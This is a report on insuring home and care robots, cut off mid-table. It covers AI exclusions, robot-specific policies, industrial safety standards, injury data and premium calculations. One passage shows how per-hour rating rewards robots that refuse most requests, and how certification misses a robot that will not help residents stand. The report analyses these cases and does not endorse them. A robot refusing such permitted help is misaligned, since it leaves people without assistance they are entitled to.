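If a hacker takes control of a robot and uses it to break a resident's arm, cyber insurance may not cover the injury. It is mainly designed to pay for stolen data, blocked systems and lost income, and it commonly excludes bodily injury and damage to physical property. *French fridges hacked, food destroyed* (Lucas, 2026) describes a similar gap after an attack affecting 350 French supermarkets ruined refrigerated food, which cyber policies were unlikely to pay for.

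General liability insurers, meanwhile, are excluding cyberattacks. DAN RRG's *Commercial General Liability Insurance* (2026), for instance, lists exclusions for cyber incidents, pollution and communicable disease. A care home with both kinds of policy could therefore have no cover for the broken arm. Some insurers restore the excluded cover for an extra premium.

### Whether an AI exclusion reaches a robot

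In July 2025 the ISO published exclusions for generative AI that American insurers could add to their policies from January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduced three of them. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so it would not affect a claim for a broken arm. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate products liability policy, so it particularly concerns robot makers.

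All three use the same definition. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can "create content or responses". The form lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples but does not limit the definition to them.

A robot that learned to grip from recordings is clearly a system trained on data, but it is less clear that a grip is "content" or a "response". The policyholder would point out that every example on the list is a kind of information, and that courts often read a general word in light of the examples beside it. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the American insurance agents' association Big “I”, distinguishes generative AI from AI that processes data and makes decisions. Choosing how hard to hold someone's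 arm looks more like making a decision than generating content.

The insurer would reply that a resident said "help me up" and the robot responded. It could add that many robots now run on adapted versions of models that generate text and images, and that some produce their movements with the techniques image generators use.

The policyholder probably has the better argument if the injury came from movement alone. When an exclusion has two reasonable meanings, American courts usually choose the one that favours the policyholder. The insurer's case is stronger if the robot also spoke. For example, if it told the resident the floor was clear and she stood up and tripped over a bag, a generated sentence helped cause the fall. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, July 2026) reported that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret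 these exclusions.

If the definition does include robots, the exclusion could apply to many accidents. It excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, and *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) explains that courts take this phrase to require only some causal connection. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. But ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and that cover may remain if the injury could have happened without AI. For example, a broken arm caused by a badly glued force sensor might still be covered.

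The exclusion might also not apply to an injury caused by a remote operator, since a person closed the robot's hand. A maker with this exclusion could then be covered when its employee steers the robot but not when the software does. It would have a financial reason to use an operator for every lift, even if the software had become better at lifting.

Some insurers write broader exclusions. Big “I” quotes one from Berkley that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". That wording plainly includes robots, but Insurance Journal explains that Berkley designed the exclusion for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It could matter to an installer with errors and omissions insurance, and much less to a household or a maker with a products policy.

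### How many exclusions regulators have approved

American insurers generally file new policy wordings with state regulators, and published approval rates differ widely. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports a rate of more than 80%. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026* reports just over 41%.

The 80% refers to requests from three insurers, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, to exclude AI from general liability policies. The 41% comes from Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings across the country. It looked at forms filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026, and found that regulators had disapproved less than 1% of the generative AI exclusions. About 58% had been neither approved nor disapproved. Many of these were probably still waiting for a decision, or had been filed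 in states where insurers can start using a form if the regulator doesn't object in time. Regulators approved more than 97% of the filings they had decided, so the lower figure doesn't show that they were resisting the exclusions.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026, Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were in force. One insurer can account for dozens of records by filing the same form in many states.

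An exclusion that is in force may still not be part of a particular policy, because insurers often file forms to have them available and then add them to only some customers' policies. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The adjuster has to read the policy and its endorsements.

The exclusions may also affect only the largest claims. According to Big “I”, insurers filed about 40% of them for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the limit of an ordinary policy. A care home might have $1 million of ordinary liability cover and a further $5 million of excess cover, with an AI exclusion only in the excess policy. Its insurance would pay a $65,000 claim for a broken arm, but the home would owe $2 million of a $3 million verdict.

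Homeowners' insurance has changed less. Insuraviews found generative AI exclusions in homeowners' policies in some states, but they concerned personal injury from AI-generated content, such as a defamatory post. An exclusion limited to that would not change a household's cover for soup spilled by a robot.

### Policies written for robots

Several insurers now sell cover that names robots explicitly. The table compares four products whose buyers and benefits are reasonably clear.

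| Insurer | Sold to | Harm to others | Other losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine HCC with Adrian Flux, UK | Households | Injury and property damage | Damage to or theft of the robot, sudden damage to the home, emergency recovery |
| Tokio Marine & Nichido, Japan | Businesses | Injury and property damage | Repairs, replacement workers, rental of another robot |
| CPIC, China | Businesses that make, sell, lease or use robots | Injury and property damage | Damage to the robot, short-term testing |
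| Axis, US | Makers and businesses that deploy robots | Injury and property damage from navigation or perception failures | Physical damage after a cyberattack, production losses |

The British policy is the closest match for a home robot. Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux launched it in October 2026. It covers the robot, the home and the household's personal liability, according to *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover* (Simms, 2026). It also pays for someone to recover the robot or disable it safely after a sudden malfunction, which could be valuable if a heavy machine froze in front of a bedroom door. *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (Beinsure, 2026) reports that Adrian Flux sells the policy as part of its home insurance, and that such robots should reach British households from 2027. The insurer therefore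 had to set a price without British claims to learn from.

For a family, the most important term is whether the personal liability section excludes relatives who live in the home, as ordinary household insurance does. Suppose it does, and the robot smashes the television and breaks the wrist of a grandmother who lives there in the same accident. The policy would pay for the television, because damage to belongings is first-party cover, but not for her injury. The insurer could cover such injuries by adding a benefit for any injured member of the household, whoever was at fault.

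The Japanese product comes from the same corporate group but is for companies (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*). *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장* (이, 2026) describes it as a way to reduce the burden on companies of adopting robots that move autonomously. *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts the premium at about 20% above that of conventional industrial cover.

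The policy also pays the wages of replacement workers or the rent for a substitute robot. This could make it easier for a manager to switch off a robot that has begun to grip too hard. It might also make the business less careful about maintenance, because a breakdown costs the business less.

Chinese insurers started earlier. CPIC launched Ji Zhi Bao in 2025, and the product covers a robot from production to deployment, according to Actuarial Post's *Insuring physical AI*. Businesses can buy cover by the day, week or month, according to (Re)in Asia. Short cover suits a company that needs a humanoid for a weekend trade fair, but a care home would need continuous cover. TMTPost's *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots* reports that Ping An sells cover for particular settings, including research, production and operations. PICC, another large insurer, covers collisions and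 typhoons, as well as system crashes caused by cyberattacks and algorithmic faults.

Yicai Global's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* quotes a manager at a robotics company who had one robot break its leg while dancing and another walk into a person. A combined policy could cover both accidents, but only the second involves liability to anyone else. Ground News' *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* gives one of the few published prices, about 5,000 yuan ($707) for each of two 60-kilogram humanoids that a university business incubator insured. This price is hard to compare with a household liability premium because much of it may cover repairs to an expensive machine.

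Axis sells a programme that covers some losses ordinary business insurance leaves out. PYMNTS reports that the programme covers physical damage when a cyberattack takes over a robot's controls, and lost production when a faulty update or sensor stops the robot without damaging anything. It also covers a company that faces a claim because it built another firm's defective sensor into its robot. Relm, another specialist insurer, sells the PONTAAI policy, which covers bodily injury and property damage among other liabilities. PYMNTS says neither product covers everyone who might be liable, so a care home and its robot's maker may still need separate policies and argue over whose insurer pays.

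### Whether any insurer charges for behaviour

Announcements of new policies mostly list what the insurer will pay for. The limits, exclusions and conditions, which could matter more to how people use the robot, are in the full wording. Adrian Flux's 2016 insurance for self-driving cars covered hacking and software failures, but according to Shelley (2016), in *Insurance for self-driving cars*, it gave no cover if the owner had not installed an update within 24 hours of its release. A similar term for a home robot would penalise owners for running old software, but would not reward better judgement by the robot.

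As far as is publicly known, none of these robot insurers yet bases its premiums on what the robot does. Their announced prices depend on the machine or the length of cover, or add a percentage to industrial rates. In car insurance, the American insurer Lemonade already charges Tesla owners less per mile when the car's software is driving. The exposure unit (what the insurer charges for) in CPIC's daily robot cover is one robot for one day. If the daily rate is the same for every task, a business pays as much for a day of folding towels as for a day of helping people out of chairs. Having the robot refuse to lift people, or teaching it to lift them more gently, would then save the business nothing on insurance until the insurer changed the price or terms at renewal.

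## What insurers of industrial robots check, and what carries over to homes

Insurers have covered factory robots for decades. They can send an engineer to watch a robot work, and they can raise the employer's premium after it injures someone. Both methods could help with home and care robots, but they depend on conditions that few homes meet.

### Four policies for one robot

Suppose a car-parts factory uses a robot arm to move metal castings. A company called an integrator chose the arm, fitted its gripper, programmed it and built the fence around it. If the arm breaks a worker's shoulder, workers' compensation pays regardless of fault. Employer's liability insurance, which American insurers usually sell in the same policy, covers some lawsuits that workers' compensation doesn't block, such as a claim from the robot's maker for a share of the damages. Machinery breakdown insurance pays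 to repair the arm after a sudden mechanical or electrical failure. The integrator's products liability insurance covers claims over the integrator's mistakes, such as building the fence within the arm's reach.

One accident can lead to claims against most of these companies. *The Robots Are Here* (Mandigo and Weireter, 2018) describes the death of a worker at an Alabama car-parts plant. She had entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault when the robot restarted and crushed her. The defendants in the resulting case were the plant and the robot's designer, manufacturer, marketer and seller.

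Employers generally pay for workers' compensation in proportion to their payroll. If a factory replaces half its welders with robots, its premium falls, even though the remaining workers may spend more time near the machines. Mandigo and Weireter, who both worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re, warn insurers not to assume that a smaller payroll means less exposure.

### Premiums that follow the employer's claims

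Experience rating adjusts an employer's premium according to its own claims. Suppose a factory would pay $100,000 a year at the average rate for its industry. The insurer expected $180,000 of claims over the past three years, but the factory had $270,000, which is 50% more. Because some of the difference is luck, the insurer gives the factory's record a weight of 40%. It raises the premium by 40% of 50%, or 20%, to $120,000. A similar factory with $90,000 of claims would pay $80,000.

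On these invented figures, a single $9,000 claim adds $2,000 a year to the premium, typically for three years. The employer can save that $6,000 by fitting a better guard, or by persuading the injured worker not to claim. Researchers usually count claims rather than injuries, so they have trouble telling these two responses apart.

WCIRB, California's workers' compensation rating bureau, studied 5,309 employers that had just become subject to experience rating and 2,644 that had not. Three years after the first rating, claim frequency had fallen 17% more at the rated employers than at unrated ones of similar size and industry.

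*Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* used data on 21,558 Ontario firms from 1998 to 2007, a period that included a 2004 reform tying premiums more closely to claims. Several kinds of claim became less common after the reform, including claims for permanent impairment, which an employer would find hard to suppress. But the declines followed longer trends, and experience rating was linked to some outcomes and not others, so the researchers suspected that firms were partly managing claims and costs. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) reports that claims fell less in British Columbia than in Ontario, but that the reductions lasted longer.

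An earlier systematic review found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012) updated that review in *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*. Experience rating probably prevents some injuries, but likely fewer than the fall in claims suggests.

### What a loss-control engineer checks

A loss-control engineer visits policyholders for the insurer and looks for ways to prevent claims. At the car-parts factory, the engineer would start with the written risk assessment. It should list every task that brings a person near the robot, including cleaning and clearing jams, with the possible injury and the precaution for each.

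The engineer checks the guards next, opening the gate in the fence to see whether the arm stops and making sure it cannot restart while someone is inside. If a light beam replaces the gate, it must be far enough away that the arm stops before a person reaches it. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so if the arm needs half a second to stop, the beam must be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus a margin.

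The engineer also tests the stop buttons. An emergency stop is for imminent danger, while a normal stop ends a shift. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, explains that a normal stop should not make the robot drop its load. For repairs, workers should cut the power and lock the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. If a technician has to move the arm with the power on, the arm should move no faster than 25 centimetres per second.

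Much of this comes from ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes it, is unrelated to the American company with the same initials that drafts insurance forms. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the integrator's work. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 of the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, such as a reliable stop, whereas the 2025 edition requires more than 20. According to The Robot Report, the new Part 1 also adds requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that work beside people without a fence.

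### How fast a robot may hit someone

When a robot shares space with workers, the engineer needs to know how hard it may touch them. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification whose content is now part of ISO 10218, sets force and pressure limits for each part of the body. IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limit matters most for sharp edges, and the force limit for broad or padded surfaces.

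For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot pins a worker against something, and twice that, 280 newtons, for a brief blow from which the worker can recoil. To turn the second limit into a speed, the specification treats the chest as a spring. The energy of the collision, ½μv², goes into compressing that spring, which stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

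v = F / √(kμ), where μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the chest (25,000 newtons per metre), m₁ the moving mass of the person (40 kilograms) and m₂ the moving mass of the robot. If the robot's moving parts and load count as 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms and v is about 0.63 metres per second. A robot arm that moves faster than this near workers needs a fence, or a sensor that slows it down when someone approaches.

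A walking humanoid would put more mass into a collision. If a 60-kilogram machine hit someone as one rigid block, μ would be 24 kilograms and the speed limit would be 0.36 metres per second. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily (2026). At that speed, the same calculation gives a force of 387 newtons, well above the factory force limit. The true force would be lower because a real humanoid has padding and joints that yield, but an underwriter would want it measured.

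### Injuries and deaths at work

Counts of people hurt by factory robots vary with the records used and the definition of a robot. The main counts come from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023); *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026); and a Korean study, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. The Ohio study also cites a search of federal severe-injury reports.

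| Place and period | What the researchers counted | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths at work | 41 | Keyword search of a federal census of workplace deaths, then manual review |
| United States, 2015–2022 | Severe injuries | 77 | Search of employers' reports to the federal safety regulator |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 | Workers' compensation claims | 1,076 | Keyword search that found 2,399 possible claims, then review by three people |
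| South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured operators | 369 | Review of reported accidents |

The American research institute NIOSH had earlier announced a higher count for a shorter period, 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015 (Occupational Health & Safety, *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center*, 2017). The counts probably differ because they define "robot" differently, since Layne notes that the word has no agreed meaning and that the injury records have no separate code for robots.

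In Layne's count, 34 of the 41 deaths involved stationary robots. In 24 cases someone was doing maintenance, often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. This is why loss-control engineers pay so much attention to locking off the power.

Among the Ohio claims, the median cost was $532 and the average was $7,718. The worker missed at least eight days in 15% of claims, and these accounted for 91% of the cost. Six workers with permanent total disabilities accounted for about half of the cost. Falls, slips and trips made up 11% of claims and 30% of the cost. Suresh and colleagues found that annual claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, which they link partly to better safety standards.

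None of these studies reports injuries per robot or per hour of operation, which an underwriter would need to set a price. The Ohio figures also omit employers that insure themselves, an option open to financially strong companies, so they may miss some of the largest robot users. They include only 64 claims involving mobile robots and 12 from health care and social assistance, too few to support many conclusions about a robot that walks around a care home.

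### From the factory to the home

Some of these lessons apply directly to homes. People at home will also clear jams with the power on, for example by pulling a towel out of a robot's hand. An insurer should also expect many small claims and a few very expensive ones. Other industrial practices rest on assumptions about the people, the task and the building that are wrong for most homes.

Workers are adults who are fit enough for the job and trained to stay clear of the machine. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 draw on experiments at the University of Mainz in Germany, in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Pain usually starts well before injury, which gives healthy adults a margin of safety. An 85-year-old with thin bones and fragile skin has a smaller margin, and someone with dementia may not be able to report the pain. The care robot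 in the earlier example gripped a resident's arm at 110 newtons instead of 60, and both forces are below the specification's 160-newton limit for the forearm.

A contact limit also does not prevent falls. A push that makes a welder take one step back could knock over a frail resident and break her hip, even if the contact itself left no bruise. Children are shorter, so an arm that would strike an adult's chest may strike a six-year-old's face, where the specification permits no blows.

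The same limits could also make a care robot too cautious. Supporting a third of a 70-kilogram resident's weight takes about 230 newtons, but the specification allows only 210 on the back or shoulders for sustained contact. Its drafters were thinking of accidental contact, not of robots that hold people up on purpose. An insurer that copied the table into a care policy would rule out much of the help that prevents falls.

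A home robot's tasks are also harder to list and test in advance. An integrator can test everything a factory arm will do, such as lifting the same 12-kilogram casting 900 times a shift, but a householder can say "bring me that pan" when the pan is full of boiling soup. A robot carrying it slowly would meet every force limit and could still scald someone.

A factory can fence people off from its robot, but homes have no such fences, and a home robot could not help anyone stand if it stopped whenever someone came within reach. Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot arm bolted to the floor generally stays in place when it stops, but a two-legged humanoid may fall over when it loses power, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button or while holding a resident.

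Finally, a factory has someone whose job is safety. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on an American standard, published in September, that sets out the duties of companies using mobile robots. A householder has no training programme or maintenance log and may not read the manual. Care homes are more like factories because they have managers, staff who can learn procedures, and accident records. An insurer could reasonably send a loss-control engineer to a care home with 80 residents, but the visit might cost more than the premium for a household paying $300 a year.

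### Which standards cover a home robot

ISO 10218 does not. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists health care and consumer uses among those outside its scope, although designers may borrow its principles.

The closest match is ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. By June 2026 a revision was in final draft, awaiting formal approval. According to ISO, the new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not medical robots, and will base some requirements on the conditions of physical contact. But IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) notes that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, sees this as a problem. A maker could follow the standard and still have to decide for itself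 how hard the robot may hold an old person's arm.

UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, covers consumer and commercial robots for service, communication, education and entertainment. Laboratories already certify products to it. It deals with hazards such as fire, electric shock and moving parts, and would help an underwriter worried about a battery fire in a home.

A committee is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must balance, which was still an early draft in mid-2026. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication before 2028 is unlikely. ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. The draft does not cover household robots or any robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Makers of home humanoids may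 still adopt its methods for falling safely.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is legally binding and applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess, including machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" whose machine-learning systems perform safety functions. A robot that uses a learned vision system to stop when it sees a child could fall into this category. But Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation never defines "self-evolving". A maker might argue that a model whose training ended before sale no longer evolves. The maker could also use conventional software for the safety functions, and then no independent body would have to examine how the robot learned to grip.

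More detailed rules on AI will come later. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a law in force since July moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to the Regulation.

### What a certificate tells an underwriter

A certificate shows that someone checked a particular design against a list of known hazards. It is most useful for parts that work independently of the learned software. If a separate circuit cuts the motor's power above a set force, the limit holds even when the robot's AI model makes a bad decision. A certificate for that circuit should stay valid after an update to the model, as long as the update cannot change the limit. Mandigo and Weireter add that complying with standards may help a maker defend itself after an accident.

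Laboratory testing is a much weaker guide to what the robot will decide to do. The robot in the home may run newer software than the version the laboratory tested. Tests of skill help only a little. Beijing Daily reports that the new Chinese standards require a robot to succeed in at least 85% of attempts to grasp fragile or easily deformed objects. A robot that meets this requirement could still fail with 15 glasses out of 100, and the success rate does not show whether those failures injure anyone.

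Safety certificates also generally don't cover harm by omission. A robot that refuses every request for help standing up creates no contact force to measure, so it could receive the same certificate as one that helps residents up.

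## Setting a first price with few claims to go on

An insurer of home robots has to name a price before it has paid many claims. It starts from the pure premium, the expected cost of claims for one unit of exposure, and adds expenses, profit and a margin for bad surprises. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, put the calculation roughly like this:

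premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, and the adjustments reflect the system's design, the sector, and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. For a home robot, most of these terms are partly guesses. But the insurer can choose how to measure exposure, and that choice affects what owners and makers do with the robot.

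### What to charge for

The simplest price is a flat amount per robot-year, however much the robot is used. A household that runs its robot for 200 hours pays as much as one that runs it for 2,000, so light users subsidise heavy ones, and some light users will go without cover. Trout and colleagues would rather measure use directly than rely on company size and revenue, the usual measures of exposure for businesses, which they call crude.

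A price per hour charges more for robots that are used more, but it lets the owner save money by switching the robot off. It also makes slow work more expensive to insure. A robot that takes two minutes to carry soup across a room costs twice as much to insure for that task as one that takes one minute, though the slower robot is probably safer.

The choice of unit matters more when the insurer compares claims records. Suppose two makers each run a fleet for a million hours. The busy fleet completes 2 million tasks and causes two injury claims. The idle fleet turns down most requests, completes 200,000 tasks and causes one claim. The idle fleet has half as many claims per hour, but it has five claims per million completed tasks against the busy fleet's one. Rating makers by the hour therefore favours those whose robots turn down requests, while rating them by the completed task rewards useful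 work.

Tasks are harder to count than hours. Folding a towel and helping someone out of a chair are both tasks, so a maker could improve its record by having its robots fold more towels, unless the insurer priced the two separately. Charging per completed task also leaves out failed attempts, which may well include those where a robot drops a pan. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Figure AI reported in September that its robots completed 237 of 420 household trials in homes where they had not trained. An insurer charging per completed task would collect 237 payments for those 420 attempts, so to collect the same total premium it would have to charge 77% more per task than if it charged for every attempt.

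In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated 25,000 software-agent jobs for customers ranging from read-only analysts to financial firms. They compared a flat price per product with a price based on the customer, the task and the trace, which is the record of each step the agent took. The flat price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. The flat price also led to adverse selection, as low-risk customers overpaid and left. But the researchers used their own rules to turn traces into losses, so a price built on the same rules was bound to do well. The result is therefore better evidence for charging by customer and task than for any particular dollar figure.

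The worked example below uses hours, because any robot can log them and makers don't yet agree on what counts as a task.

### Injuries that robots have already caused

The best-documented injuries to the public from humanoids happened at shows. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes a Unitree robot that kicked a 5-year-old girl in the face while performing martial arts at a science museum in Hubei. She lost four teeth, and her family settled with the museum's operator. The AI Incident Database lists a June 2026 case in which a humanoid kicked a boy in the abdomen at a show in Xinjiang. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a robot in Chengdu collided with and injured an elderly spectator. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025)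 also describes a robot that kicked an engineer while copying human movements.

None of these accidents happened in a home, and a home robot has little reason to make movements such as roundhouse kicks. But the accidents show that children and old people come within reach of robots. Nobody knows how many hours of shows took place without an injury, so an insurer can't calculate an injury rate from these cases.

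Reports from homes are mostly about property damage. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide* (Alvy, 2026) reports that Emily Kate Genatowski, a historian who lived with a humanoid for a year, ended up with broken crockery and could find no company to insure the robot. The Next Web (2026) reports on a lawsuit accusing the start-up The Bot Company of testing household robots in a rented house without the owner's consent and leaving the house damaged.

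A lawsuit against Figure AI contains allegations about how badly its robots could hurt someone. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he warned executives about its robots. According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Gruendel says that a Figure 02 robot in impact tests hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he estimated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, cutting a quarter-inch gash in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee, and that the chief engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked.

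Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the allegations had not gone to trial as of early December 2026. The tests concerned the Figure 02, which worked in a car factory, not the later model that Figure has been trying out in homes.

An underwriter can investigate how bad a loss could get before the court rules. Trout and colleagues suggest doing this by deliberately trying to make a system fail, which for a robot would include measuring how hard it can hit. If the measurement were similar to Gruendel's estimate, the underwriter would have to allow for a brain injury costing millions of dollars, however rare. The complaint also alleges, according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. An underwriter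 would want to know whether any maker keeps such records, since a company without them can't show how often its robots nearly hurt someone.

### Borrowing figures from dogs, care homes and operating theatres

With so few robot injuries on record, the underwriter has to borrow figures from other risks. Dogs are a fairly good stand-in for a home robot. They move around the house by themselves and sometimes hurt visitors, and household liability insurance usually pays. The Insurance Information Institute, an American trade body, counted about 22,700 dog-related injury claims in 2024, at an average of roughly $69,000. The United States has around 90 million dogs, which works out to about one claim a year for every 4,000 dogs, or $17 a year per dog. A robot that worked 1,000 hours a year and caused as many claims a year as a dog would have 0.25 claims per million hours.

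This probably understates the risk per insured dog, because many owners have no liability insurance. Unlike a dog, a care robot may also carry hot soup or support a person's weight.

Robots can hurt people by being in the way. Rosen, Mack and Noonan (2013), in *Slipping and tripping*, estimated that falls involving rugs and carpets sent 37,991 Americans aged 65 or over to emergency departments each year from 2001 to 2008. That is about one older person in 1,000, and nearly three-quarters of the falls happened at home. Tripping over a parked robot is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than tripping over one's own rug, because there is a company to blame.

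Recall notices for other powered household machines are of limited help in setting a first price. ABC7 Chicago's *LawnBott lawn mowers recalled due to laceration hazard* covers about 530 robotic mowers and one report of minor cuts. That is nearly two injuries per 1,000 machines, but over an unknown period, and one more report would have doubled the rate. The maker of a robotic pool vacuum recalled for burn and fire hazards had received ten incident reports, according to MyParisTexas. Such reports may never become claims, and the notices do not record hours of use.

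For a care robot that touches patients, patient lifts, the hoists that carers use to move people from bed to chair, are a closer comparison than surgical robots. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that falls from these lifts have caused fractures, head injuries and deaths, but an insurer can't calculate a rate without knowing how many lifts were performed. Surgical robots do have a rate. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues examined 10,624 reports to the same agency from 2000 to 2013, which included 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, and found about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations from 2007. That rate is a poor guide to care robots because a surgeon controls the robot, surgery is dangerous anyway, and a report doesn't prove that the robot caused the injury.

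Care homes have the highest claim costs. Studies by the broker Aon in the late 2010s found that American long-term-care liability claims cost somewhat over $2,000 a year per occupied bed, with roughly one claim a year per 100 beds. American health officials have estimated that a home with 100 beds reports between 100 and 200 falls a year, so only a small fraction of falls lead to a claim. Residents are also unusually easy to hurt. Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein (2025), in *Robots in Nursing Homes*, note that nursing home residents make up fewer than 5% of older Americans but 20% of deaths from falls in that age group. Half of residents have moderate to severe cognitive impairment.

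Suppose a robot serves 20 beds and takes over 5% of the work that leads to liability claims. If it does that work as well as the staff did, its share of the claims is about $2,000 a year. The home's total claims cost hasn't changed, because the staff now cause fewer claims. But an insurer that covers only the robot's maker takes on $2,000 a year in new losses and gets none of the savings, so it will charge for those losses.

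### A price for 10,000 robots

The numbers in this example are invented. An insurer covers 10,000 home robots that each work 1,000 hours a year, or 10 million hours a year in total. The underwriter starts with the dog rate and doubles it to 0.5 injury claims per million hours because of the soup. The underwriter sets the average claim at $30,000, which is less than a dog bite costs. It is well above the Ohio average of under $8,000 for robot injuries at work, because workers' compensation doesn't pay for pain and suffering.

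The insurer then expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 claims, costing $150,000. Dividing that cost among 10,000 robots gives a pure premium of $15 per robot-year, or 1.5 cents an hour.

The average claim is a weak point in this calculation. If eleven claims cost $5,000 each and a twelfth costs $305,000, the average is $30,000. Without the twelfth, it is $5,000. Insurers often estimate the cost of ordinary claims from their own records and the cost of very large ones from a wider set of accidents. This keeps a maker's price from multiplying after one terrible accident, or from falling to almost nothing because the maker has been lucky so far.

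### Twelve claims in the first year

At the end of the year the insurer has received 12 claims instead of the expected five. Based on this record alone, the rate would be 1.2 claims per million hours and the premium would be $36. The underwriter has to decide how far to move the premium from $15 towards $36. Actuaries call the weight they give to the record its credibility.

One method is Bayesian updating, in which the underwriter first states how sure they were of their initial estimate. Here they use a gamma distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible claim rate is, with shape 2 and rate 4. Its average is 2/4, or 0.5 claims per million hours, and there is a 90% probability that the claim rate is between about 0.09 and 1.2. In effect, the underwriter gives the evidence borrowed from dogs and mowers the same weight as two claims in 4 million hours of watching robots.

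To update the curve, the underwriter adds the new claims to the first number and the new hours, in millions, to the second:

(2 + 12) / (4 + 10) = 14 / 14 = 1.0

The new estimate is one claim per million hours, which doubles the pure premium to $30. The year's record has a weight of 10/14, or about 71%, in this estimate.

An older method, limited-fluctuation credibility, sets the number of claims a record needs before its own average is steady enough to use alone. A common standard requires a 90% chance that the claim count falls within 5% of its expected value. If claims are random and independent, this takes (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. A smaller record with n claims gets a weight of √(n/1,082). For 12 claims the weight is about 10.5%, so combining the record's own rate of 1.2 with the prior estimate of 0.5 gives 0.105 × 1.2 + 0.895 × 0.5, or about 0.57.

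| Method | Claims per million hours | Pure premium per robot-year |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate only | 0.5 | $15 |
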